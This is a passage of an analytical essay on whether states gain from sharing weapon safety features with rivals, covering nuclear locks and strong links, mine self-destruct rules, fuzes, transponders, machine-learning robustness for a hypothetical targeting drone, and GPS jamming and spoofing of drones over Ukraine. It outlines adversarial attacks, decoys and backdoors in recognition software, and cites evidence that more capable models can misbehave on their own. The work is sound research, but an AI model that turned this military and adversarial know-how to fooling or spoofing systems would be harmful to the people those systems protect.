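Control can also weaken after a war has begun. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner 2020) examines what might happen after an American president ordered a small nuclear strike. The president could send a code that unlocked only the missiles needed. But a president who feared losing contact, or who wanted commanders to be able to respond to new threats, might instead release a universal code for all land-based and submarine missiles. Crews could then launch additional missiles without further authorization. Ten people control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two of those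 people are enough to launch. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base and might take weeks for submarines at sea. American control would therefore be weakest when an enemy trying to keep the war limited most needed it.

### Distinguishing an attack from an accident

A PAL is designed to stop the wrong person from using a weapon, but a weapon may also catch fire or fall out of an aircraft. Designers tried to deal with such accidents partly with environmental sensing devices, which keep a weapon from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real attack. A missile warhead, for example, should experience strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration, a sequence it would not go through in a burning truck.

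Some accidents resemble attacks. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have over a target. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia Laboratories, later noted that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The effects of fire were also hard to predict. Plummer and Greenwood explain that engineers had assumed melting solder would break a weapon's circuits and leave it harmless, but that charred insulation could just as well let power reach a safety switch.

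Sandia developed a better system in 1972. It puts the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray energy. Energy can reach those parts only through two "strong links", rugged mechanical switches that each need a particular pattern of pulses, often 24 of them. Most lock if they receive a wrong pulse. One link responds to a code the operator enters, and the other to signs that the weapon is on the right flight path. The weapon also contains a "weak link", such as a capacitor that it needs to detonate. In a fire, the capacitor melts before the barrier or the strong links fail.

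In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a panel report for the House Armed Services Committee, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) put the chance of an accident defeating one strong link at less than one in a thousand. Two links would bring it below one in a million, the official requirement, but only if they failed independently. If one in ten of the accidents that defeated the first link also defeated the second, the chance of defeating both would be one in 10,000. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledged that designers sometimes lacked the space to make the two paths fully independent.

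These devices have little effect on a weapon's range or explosive power, but they add parts that must work in wartime. If each of a weapon's two strong links opened properly 99.9 percent of the time, the links would prevent about two in every thousand weapons from working. Installing the devices was a bigger obstacle, since some older weapons had no room for them. Drell and colleagues considered the system relatively simple and inexpensive, yet only 52 percent of the American stockpile had it at the start of 1990.

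### Mines and torpedoes with a time limit

Naval mines and torpedoes raised a similar problem much earlier, because they can stay dangerous after their purpose has passed. The eighth Hague Convention, of 1907, requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. Unanchored mines must do so within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed.

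A navy loses very little under these rules. A mine that has drifted off no longer blocks its channel and may sink the navy's own ships. A torpedo that has missed might still hit another enemy ship, but it might equally hit a neutral one. Floating mines may stay active for up to an hour, so a fleeing ship can still drop them in the path of its pursuers. Countries whose mines did not yet meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible", so the convention is better evidence of what governments thought they could give up than of how well the mechanisms worked.

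The 1996 protocol on mines, an amended part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it stop working, typically because its battery runs down. After 120 days, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine. If 100 of 1,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the most the protocol allows, the back-up has to work on at least 99 of them.

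How much a time limit reduces a minefield's military value depends on how long the minefield is needed. If it only has to delay an advance for three days, a 30-day limit doesn't weaken it and lets the owner's troops cross the same ground later. If the front stays still for a year, the owner has to keep laying new mines, and an enemy that knows the schedule can time its attack. A rival would gain from the time limit in both peace and war, though in a short war the gain might come only after the fighting had stopped.

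### Warheads that became safer and less effective

Some safety measures affected the warhead itself. The clearest case is the W47, which armed the American submarine-launched Polaris missile.

A warhead like the W47 contains chemical explosive around a core of nuclear material. In normal use, the explosive compresses the core evenly and starts a nuclear reaction. Designers want a warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that a bullet or crash that sets off the explosive at a single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear warheads, could not make the W47 safe in this way before a moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1958. Instead, it added a mechanical safing device, a wire of neutron-absorbing metal that sat in the core to suppress a nuclear reaction and had to be pulled out to arm the warhead.

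Corrosion ruined the W47's safety mechanism. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that the mechanism failed to finish arming in many of the warheads sampled, so a "large fraction" of W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as they aged. The report gives no percentage. All three worked at Livermore and were arguing against limits on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to emphasise problems that required tests to fix, though they were also reporting a failure in their own laboratory's weapon.

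The safing device would have helped the Soviet Union both by making an accidental nuclear explosion less likely and by sparing Soviet targets in a war. It had disabled part of the United States' deterrent unnoticed. The repair was a new nuclear trigger that was one-point safe without a mechanical device. This kept the protection against accidents and restored the warhead's reliability, so Soviet leaders would have had much less reason to welcome it. The same safety goal had a negative Δe with the first design and, compared with the corroded warheads, a positive Δe with the second.

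Changing the explosive could also reduce a weapon's performance. In 1959, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos, the other design laboratory, killed six people. They involved the type of explosive planned for the W52, the warhead of the Army's Sergeant missile, so the laboratory switched to one that was safer but somewhat less energetic. The test moratorium prevented a full trial, so scientists relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were confident enough not to test the warhead immediately when the moratorium ended in 1961, and it entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos tested it, the explosion was only a fraction of the expected size, too small to be militarily acceptable. The laboratory successfully tested a new design within three months.

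Insensitive high explosive came into use in 1979. It is much harder to set off by accident, as these figures from Drell and colleagues show:

| What it takes to set off the explosive | Conventional | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest explosive charge | About 0.001 ounces | More than 4 ounces |
| Shock pressure | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |
| Speed of impact | About 100 mph | 1,200–1,300 mph |

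The main benefit of insensitive explosive is to prevent plutonium from being scattered. The panel estimated that a detonation of the explosive in a typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a designer needs roughly one and a half times the weight for the same energy. A bomb may have room for the extra explosive, but a nuclear artillery shell has very little because it has to fit inside a gun barrel.

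In 1983, when the Navy was planning the W88 warhead for its Trident II missile, it had to choose between insensitive and conventional explosive. Insensitive explosive would have meant slightly less powerful warheads, perhaps 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. A 10 percent cut in range reduces the area a missile can reach by 19 percent. The Navy chose conventional explosive. Officials judged the safety benefit of insensitive explosive to be minor because the missiles spent their time on submarines, away from the public.

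This decision was consistent with the Pentagon's written priorities, which Miller and colleagues list in order as nuclear safety, size and weight, prevention of plutonium dispersal, operational reliability, and yield. Preventing a nuclear explosion ranked first, but keeping the warhead small and light ranked above preventing the spread of plutonium.

The performance lost to safety features also depended on how many warheads the missile carried. Drell and colleagues expected future arms reductions to leave fewer on each Trident II. With a lighter load, a missile with insensitive explosive and a safer rocket propellant could fly farther than the existing version did with eight warheads. An arms control agreement might therefore have made a safer design acceptable to the Navy. The Navy would also have been able to reach more distant targets, although with fewer warheads.

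Some losses of performance were less predictable. In January 1981, the W80 cruise missile warhead produced only a small part of its intended yield in a low-temperature test. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* says the failure occurred because the warhead's insensitive explosive burned poorly in the cold. Miller and colleagues describe the same failure without naming the explosive as the cause, and report a similar but milder problem in a B61 bomb. Designers changed both warheads and recovered the lost performance, but they could do so only because cold tests had revealed the problem.

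### Fuzes that fail less often

Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets over an area. A bomblet that fails to explode on landing does not hurt the enemy, and it may lie there for years until a farmer or a child disturbs it. With a more reliable impact fuze, more bomblets explode on landing, so the weapon is more effective and leaves fewer unexploded bomblets to endanger civilians.

Suppose an attacker scatters 1,000 bomblets over a column of vehicles, and each explosion has a 2 percent chance of disabling one:

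| Fuze | Explode on landing | Vehicles disabled, on average | Left unexploded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dud rate | 900 | 18 | 100 |
| 1% dud rate | 990 | 19.8 | 10 |
| 10% dud rate, with a self-destruct device that works on 90% of duds | 900 | 18 | 10 |

Cutting the dud rate from 10 to 1 percent reduces the number of unexploded bomblets by 90 percent and increases the number of vehicles disabled by 10 percent. The attacker could instead get the same military effect by scattering about 909 bomblets rather than 1,000, which would leave about nine unexploded.

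The better fuze turns 90 duds into 90 explosions, so the country being attacked gains only if a dud left in its soil does more harm, on average, than a bomblet that explodes on arrival. This might be true of an attack on farmland near a village, where few soldiers are present and people will return to the fields. It is less likely for an attack on a crowded military camp.

The self-destruct device in the last row of the table gives the defender a better result. It blows up most of the duds a short time after the attack, when the vehicles may have moved on, so it clears the ground without making the first attack more effective. A delayed explosion can still kill someone. A government that could choose its rival's technology would prefer the self-destruct device to the better impact fuze, even though both leave ten bomblets behind.

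Real dud rates are harder to determine than this example suggests, because a fuze that works on a hard test range may fail in mud, snow or trees. Militaries can also be slow to adopt a fuze that would serve their own interests. In 2008 the US Department of Defense decided that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped that deadline in 2017. Better fuzes cost money and replacing a large stockpile takes time, so an army may keep an inferior weapon it already owns.

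### Transponders that the enemy could read

An identification transponder automatically answers a radio query with a coded reply, so friendly forces know not to shoot. In the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese MiG fighters carried one called the SRO-2. TacAirNet's *How Combat Tree Made the F-4 Phantom II the Deadliest Fighter* (2017) explains that such transponders kept the North's ground controllers and missile crews from mistaking its fighters for American ones.

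American forces found a way to use the replies that MiGs sent to North Vietnamese ground stations. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, EC-121D radar aircraft began carrying a device called QRC-248 in May 1967. It let their crews tell which radar blips were MiGs, even at low altitude, where the fighters were difficult to identify. At first, the crews had to wait for the ground stations to query the MiGs, because American commanders feared that sending their own queries would give away the secret. The site credits better use of the device with helping to bring down four MiGs in October 1967.

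A later system, Combat Tree, gave F-4 Phantom fighters the same ability. It could send the query itself, and the MiG's transponder would reply automatically. A contributor to the online discussion *qrc 248 and combat tree an apx 81*, drawing on the book *Clashes*, put Combat Tree's range at 50 to 60 nautical miles and thought the North Vietnamese had almost certainly come to suspect the SRO-2. These accounts come from enthusiasts, not official records, so the basic method is better established than the range or the number of kills it made possible.

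Once North Vietnamese commanders suspected that the transponder might attract American missiles, they had to weigh that risk against the risk that their own side would shoot down a pilot who switched it off. If, for example, leaving it on added 2 percentage points to the chance that an American would shoot the pilot down, and switching it off added 1 point to the chance that the pilot's own side would, the pilot would be safer with it off.

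The transponder reduced North Vietnamese friendly fire, but it also let American pilots find and identify MiGs, so the United States had reason to want it kept in enemy aircraft during the war. This benefit depended on secrecy, which is why commanders initially gave up some of it by forbidding queries. Frketic and colleagues expected an enemy to be suspicious of an offer of safety help, and this case supports that suspicion. A government offered a new transponder by its rival would want to know who else could read it.

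Encryption can reduce the problem by making a transponder reply only to a query with the right code. The owner then has to distribute the codes and keep the equipment working, and a mistake can leave a friendly aircraft unidentified, as happened with the British Tornado in 2003. Any safety function that depends on an outside signal has a similar weakness. For example, an enemy can jam the radio links that let operators recall drones.

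### Which parts engineers could separate

Over the years, the United States added modern safety and security features to the B61 bomb, including coded locks and a way to disable the bomb on command. Miller and colleagues reported that engineers made all of these changes without a nuclear test, except for the switch to insensitive explosive. Engineers could put a lock in the arming circuit without changing the nuclear part of the weapon. That part relied on the explosive to work, so changing the explosive meant checking the whole bomb again.

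The border drone has parts of both kinds. Its arming lock is similar to a bomb's, and the timer that shuts it down after two hours is similar to a mine's. Engineers can test the lock and timer without touching the target-recognition software, and a rival could welcome them for the same reasons. A recall signal is more like a transponder, because its safety depends on who else can send or block it.

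Older weapons offer much less guidance about the recognition software, which learned from examples both to identify tractors and to find camouflaged tanks. It has no separate component for each task, so training it to make fewer mistakes about tractors may change how it responds to tanks, decoys and everything else. Engineers need experiments on such systems to find out whether they can improve one task without the other. The W52 shows the risk of relying on calculation alone. Its experienced designers changed one ingredient in a weapon they understood well and put it into service before discovering how much power it had lost.

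## What machine-learning experiments show about separating control from performance

On the border drone, "AI safety" covers four layers of protection, which affect its fighting power differently:

- controls outside the model (the trained network that recognises targets), such as an arming code, an abort command, and limits on where and for how long the drone may operate;
- natural robustness, for instance to fog or unfamiliar ground;
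- adversarial robustness, for instance to decoys;
- calibrated confidence, meaning that the software is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, together with a rule that hands doubtful cases back to a human.

Controls outside the model resemble the locks and timers on older weapons and should affect fighting power in much the same way. They work regardless of the network's output, so a drone that has left its permitted area cannot fire, even if its software identifies a tank with 99 percent confidence.

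Protection against hacking has more effect in war. The owner needs it so that outsiders cannot send or block an abort command, but it also closes a route an enemy might use. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, if the attacker can get access. A neighbour that helped secure the abort command might therefore give up one of its better ways to defeat the drone.

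### Recognising vehicles in unfamiliar conditions

Much of the evidence on natural robustness comes from ImageNet, a test in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 everyday categories. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. In the synthetic conditions, researchers had altered existing photographs by adding blur, simulated fog or changes designed to cause errors. The other conditions used unaltered photographs that differed from the training set in some ordinary way, such as showing objects in unusual scenes.

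A good classifier scores well almost anywhere, so a high score on unfamiliar photographs does not by itself show robustness. In the paper's example, one model gets 80 percent right on the standard test and 75 percent on the unfamiliar one, while another gets 90 and 76 percent. The second model is better on both tests, but it loses 14 points between them and the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend to 78 standard models, which gives the score on unfamiliar photographs to expect from a model's standard score. They then defined

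effective robustness = actual score on unfamiliar photographs − score predicted by the trend

By this measure, techniques designed to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on photographs from new sources. Training on much larger and more varied image collections sometimes helped a little. In the best case on a replica of the ImageNet test, a model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the 8.6 expected from the trend.

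The most dependable way to reduce the drone's mistakes over unfamiliar ground is therefore to make it better at recognising vehicles in general. The drone would then fire at fewer tractors and find more tanks, so Δe, the gain in combat effectiveness, would be positive.

Models that improve under one kind of natural change in conditions also tend to do well under others. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency among more than 100,000 models. Training a drone for fog might therefore help it work through smoke, which armies lay to hide from the enemy.

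The benefit can also end abruptly. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage under one degree of change may disappear when the change becomes only slightly stronger. Testing a model in thin fog therefore gives only weak evidence of how it will perform in thick fog.

### Training against deliberate tricks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the software fail. In the best-known cases, the alteration to a picture is too slight for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each training picture that does the most damage and then adjusts the network to get the altered picture right. In symbols, it looks for

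min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no part of δ larger than ε

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, and f the network, whose adjustable settings are θ. L is the penalty for a wrong answer, δ is the change to the picture, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The "max" finds the change that gives the current network the highest penalty, and the "min" finds the settings that make that penalty as low as possible.

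This defence can make the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off exists in a simple setting. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a numerical example in which a classifier must choose between two labels, say "tank" and "tractor". It has one strong clue, which is right 90 percent of the time, and many weak ones, each barely better than a guess.

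Suppose a classifier has one strong clue, which is right 90 percent of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak clue leans towards the right answer by 0.1 on average, with random noise ten times that size. Averaging the weak clues cancels out most of the noise, so the average is almost never wrong. But an attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.2 in the wrong direction, well within the usual noise, makes the average almost always wrong. The same shift is too small to reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that relies on it is still right 90 percent of the time.

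In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published TRADES, a training method with a setting that lets engineers choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for resistance to attack.

Better methods, larger models and more data have since narrowed the gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained models came from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public scoreboard set up because developers' own tests often overestimated robustness. The table gives average results for three of the tests, in which the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. The two CIFAR tests use tiny pictures in 10 or 100 categories.

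| Test | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Gap to ordinary models of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The best models did much better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 75.3 percent of attacked ones. On unaltered pictures, one robust ImageNet model scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but another scored 20.5 points lower. Bunzel took many of the ordinary models' ImageNet scores from the original training recipes, and improved recipes would probably have widened the gap.

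*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested attacks on 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times more data cut the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percent, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4 percent. The attacks included random noise and simulated weather, so they were a milder test than RobustBench's.

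Newer models that combine pictures with language have the same weakness. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that their performance under attack was near zero without a defence. Large-scale adversarial training during the first stage of learning helped most. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses it both in that stage and in later training, and reports record robustness with little loss of general usefulness. The trade-off therefore looks less fixed than it did in 2018, though researchers were still trying to reconcile the two goals in 2026 (*Robust Alignment*).

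Adversarial training is close to the worst repair the neighbour could offer for its own purposes. It may make the drone slightly more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in peacetime, and it makes the drone harder to fool in a war.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

A neighbour might hope to improve the drone's performance in fog without making it harder to deceive, and results from Taori and colleagues give that hope some support. They checked whether models that resisted synthetic changes also did well on the replica of the ImageNet test. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.24 for simulated corruptions such as blur and −0.05 for deliberate attacks, so a model's resistance to attack was almost no help in predicting how it would handle new photographs.

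There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models labelled neighbouring video frames more consistently than other models, which can give different labels to frames that look nearly identical to a person. They scored 6.7 points above the trend on one video test, but adversarial training still lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points for one common design, because the models had started from lower accuracy. One adversarially trained model also beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points on paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects.

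*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found that, within a single design, adversarial robustness (resistance to attack) traded off against natural robustness. Adversarial training improved adversarial robustness, while initial training on more data, or on unlabelled data, improved natural robustness. This suggests that the two can be separated, and that a helper could supply one method and withhold the other.

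Other results are less clear. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the correlation between resistance to attack and other test scores varied widely from test to test and was sometimes negative. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) looked at weaker attacks and found exceptions to the earlier finding that adversarial training harms performance under changed conditions. Mild adversarial training might therefore help with both problems, so a helper could not count on improving only one.

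### Safety scores that rise with capability

The same question arises for AI systems generally, since a test labeled "safety" may mostly measure ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this with 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captured the most variation among the models, about 71 percent. They used each model's total on this combination as its capability score.

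They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A result of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For image classifiers, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy. They rescored the tests where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
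|---|---|
| Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting prompts meant to defeat a chat model's safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Resisting small deliberate changes to pictures | −41.8% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

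Scores on about half of the safety tests largely followed capability. As general accuracy rose, accuracy on difficult natural photographs rose almost in step, while resistance to deliberate changes to the images tended to fall among 63 adversarially trained models. Both results fit Taori and colleagues' findings.

Sharing a safety measure with a rival can be harmful even if the measure has a low correlation with general capability. In these results, resistance to deception has little to do with a model's overall ability, but it is central to fighting an enemy who uses decoys. The correlations also compare different models, so they cannot show how a particular repair would affect a particular drone.

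Later work suggests that safety scores are harder to interpret than they seemed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 models tested.

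The correlation with capability also depended on the measure. Scores that gave equal weight to spotting safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test. Scores that counted only the safe records correlated at 0.85 among the first nine models tested but at 0.16 once more were included, so a conclusion from a handful of models can evidently disappear in a larger sample.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that capability tests mostly ranked models consistently, while tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not. Two governments that agreed to raise their weapons' safety scores would therefore first have to agree on which tests to use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models can be more vulnerable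 to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

### Handing doubtful cases to a human

The choice of measure can greatly affect how strongly calibration correlates with accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures across image classifiers. The Brier score, which penalises the gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, had a 98.5 percent correlation with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, had a 15.2 percent correlation.

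The difference arises because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one classifier always reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, while another always reports 95 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score adds a term for remaining uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second.

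Engineers can therefore improve a drone's calibration without making it much better at recognising tanks. The effect in battle depends on how the drone uses its confidence. Suppose it classifies 100 vehicles, 80 with high confidence and 20 with low confidence, and gets 78 of the first group and 12 of the second right. If it acts on every answer, it makes 10 mistakes. If it refers the 20 low-confidence cases to an operator who gets 19 right, the total falls to three.

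With a working radio link, better calibration helps the owner in both peace and war. If the neighbour jams the link in wartime, a drone that holds fire on doubtful cases will let some real targets go, so the neighbour could make Δe negative by jamming. The owner could respond by letting the drone fire at lower confidence once war began, just as the US Air Force once set its missile codes to zeros. The neighbour could also set out ambiguous objects to swamp the operators with requests. A drone calibrated on ordinary pictures may still be confident and wrong about a decoy, such as a good plywood tank.

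### Attacks outside the laboratory

The value of a rival's vulnerability to adversarial attacks depends on whether anyone can exploit it in the field. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. RAND, an American research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, published a more sceptical report in December 2022. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues judged that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to American forces than academic research implied.

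Researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns meant to confuse recognition software. The test favoured the attacker, who had complete knowledge of the software. When the researchers added the patterns digitally to stored images, detection fell almost to zero. In the field, the patterns stopped working once the drone was more than about 100 feet up, because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. At realistic surveillance distances, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field.

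If errors in different frames were independent, even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of video frames would let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. But neighbouring frames look similar, so the failures would probably come in longer runs and the vehicle might stay hidden for longer.

Simple methods sometimes reduced accuracy more than sophisticated ones. In a test of software that identifies speakers from voice recordings, an advanced attack cut accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while one basic change to the signal cut it to 32 percent.

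The owner can also repair a weakness after discovering it. In a simulation with radar images, reflectors on vehicles cut a recognition system's score from 57 to 32, but retraining brought it back to 56. RAND expected software fixes to take days or weeks once the owner had noticed an attack. A neighbour that leaves a flaw unrepaired may therefore be able to exploit it only once, though a trick that hides targets could work for longer because nobody notices what the software has missed.

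RAND's main defence was to combine several types of sensor, and it used a civilian accident to show why the details matter. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement. Uber later changed the software to keep that record. A drone with the same change would be less likely to misjudge a tractor and harder to fool with camouflage. This kind of repair greatly improves safety, but its Δe is probably large too.

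The RAND study covered only attempts to hide objects and left decoys to future work. Its reassuring result therefore provides little evidence about decoys such as plywood tanks, which an army can build without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

The US government has funded research on both defences and field tests. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD produced a testbed for defences and, according to DARPA (2021), further developed an existing software library for testing and protecting machine-learning systems. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had handed the programme's defensive technology to the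 Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a team to attack military AI as an enemy might. Researchers had mostly tested such attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, so DARPA considered the operational risks "largely unknown". AFCEA described a plan for four exercises over nine months, with tests on unmanned ground vehicles. DARPA (2025) excluded language models from SABER's scope.

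*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the work in February, but no SABER results appear to be public. A neighbour would therefore have to guess at Δe, which the weapon's owner may not know either.

### A drone that works in fog but attacks decoys

Suppose the neighbour offers the drone's owner thousands of labelled photographs of tractors, trucks and tanks in fog. There is fog on one day in five. Before training on the photographs, the drone recognises 90 percent of real tanks on clear days and 60 percent in fog, or 84 percent overall. After training, it still recognises 90 percent on clear days but now recognises 80 percent in fog, or 88 percent overall. It attacks 70 percent of the plywood tanks it passes, both before and after training.

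In a war, the neighbour sets out one decoy for every real tank. The drones have a limited supply of missiles, so the share aimed at real tanks can measure their combat effectiveness. The table also reuses figures from the earlier repair example: a 2-percentage-point cut in the chance of an accident, 100 units of harm from an accident, and up to 500 units from the drones in a war.

| Help given | Real tanks attacked, per 100 | Decoys attacked, per 100 | Missiles aimed at real tanks | Probability of war at which the interest reverses |
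|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 70 | 54.5% | — |
| Fog training | 88 | 70 | 55.7% | 26% |
| Fog training and better decoy detection | 88 | 20 | 81.5% | 1.5% |

Fog training alone is worth offering unless war is quite likely, because the decoys still absorb many of the missiles. If the neighbour had no decoys, the same training would raise the missiles' effectiveness by 4 points and would stop being worth offering once the chance of war passed about 9 percent. If the package also includes better decoy detection, it is not worth offering at almost any realistic chance of war.

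With the right training method, the neighbour might be able to help the drone in fog without also helping it detect decoys. The experiments suggest that training on more varied pictures can improve recognition in ordinary conditions without adding much resistance to deliberate attack. Radar would also work in fog, but it could expose the decoys because plywood reflects much less of its signal than steel does.

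Preventing the owner from going further would be harder. The owner can collect pictures of decoys, retrain the software and use published defensive tools without the neighbour's help. The neighbour's plywood tanks might therefore work only in the first weeks of a war.

The owner might also suspect that the photographs were a trick. In a small RAND experiment, an attacker who knew neither the classifier's design nor its training data cut its accuracy from 73 to 18 percent. Knowing the training data lowered accuracy to 16 percent, so supplying the photographs would give the neighbour little extra advantage in this kind of attack. A backdoor, a hidden flaw that only a chosen trigger activates, would be a more serious danger.

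Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeated adjustment for a narrow setting can worsen performance in others. A drone tuned for peacetime patrols over border farmland might therefore do badly in a wartime city. That could spare some of the neighbour's tanks but also kill its civilians.

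Laboratory tests leave out much of what matters for weapons. A standard accuracy score penalizes confusing two breeds of dog as heavily as confusing an ambulance with a tank. ImageNet also tests only whether a model labels an image correctly, while a drone must first find the vehicle in a wide scene. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) extends robustness testing to such tasks, but its fog and snow are simulated.

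A plywood tank is a real object built to look like a tank, not a slightly altered picture of something else, so a model could resist every permitted change to an image's pixels and still attack the decoy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that classifiers trained to resist such changes still do not sort images as people do. To judge its offer, the neighbour would need tests with real tractors, tanks and decoys in the same fog, with a separate count of how often the drone would fire at each.

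## What the drone war over Ukraine shows

A drone can recognise every vehicle correctly and still attack the wrong place if its navigation is wrong. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have tried to defeat each other's drones by interfering with their satellite navigation and radio links. This takes less knowledge of the enemy than fooling a recognition network, because the format of civilian satellite signals is public.

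In 2026, some of the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian oil ports came down in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, four NATO members that are not fighting in the war.

### How a drone loses its way

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive:

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending)

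A drone's receiver calculates its position from its distances to four satellites. Three would be enough if its clock were perfect, but it needs the fourth to work out the clock's error. Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small timing errors produce large position errors. The autopilot compares the calculated position with a stored route and steers to correct any difference.

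Jamming works because the real signals are faint. The satellites are roughly 20,000 kilometres up, and a signal weakens with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres from the drone is 1,000 times closer, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger. Many long-range drones can keep navigating for a while with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but small errors add up and the drone drifts off course.

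Spoofing gives the attacker some influence over where the drone goes. According to bb.lv's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026), the drone loses the satellite signal, searches for a new one, and locks on to a false signal much stronger than the real one. The false signal makes the drone appear to be deeper inside Russia than it is, so the autopilot turns west, towards the Baltic states, to get back to its route. Ramsey Faragher, a British navigation specialist, told the site that an attacker could also distort the time codes in the drone's computer.

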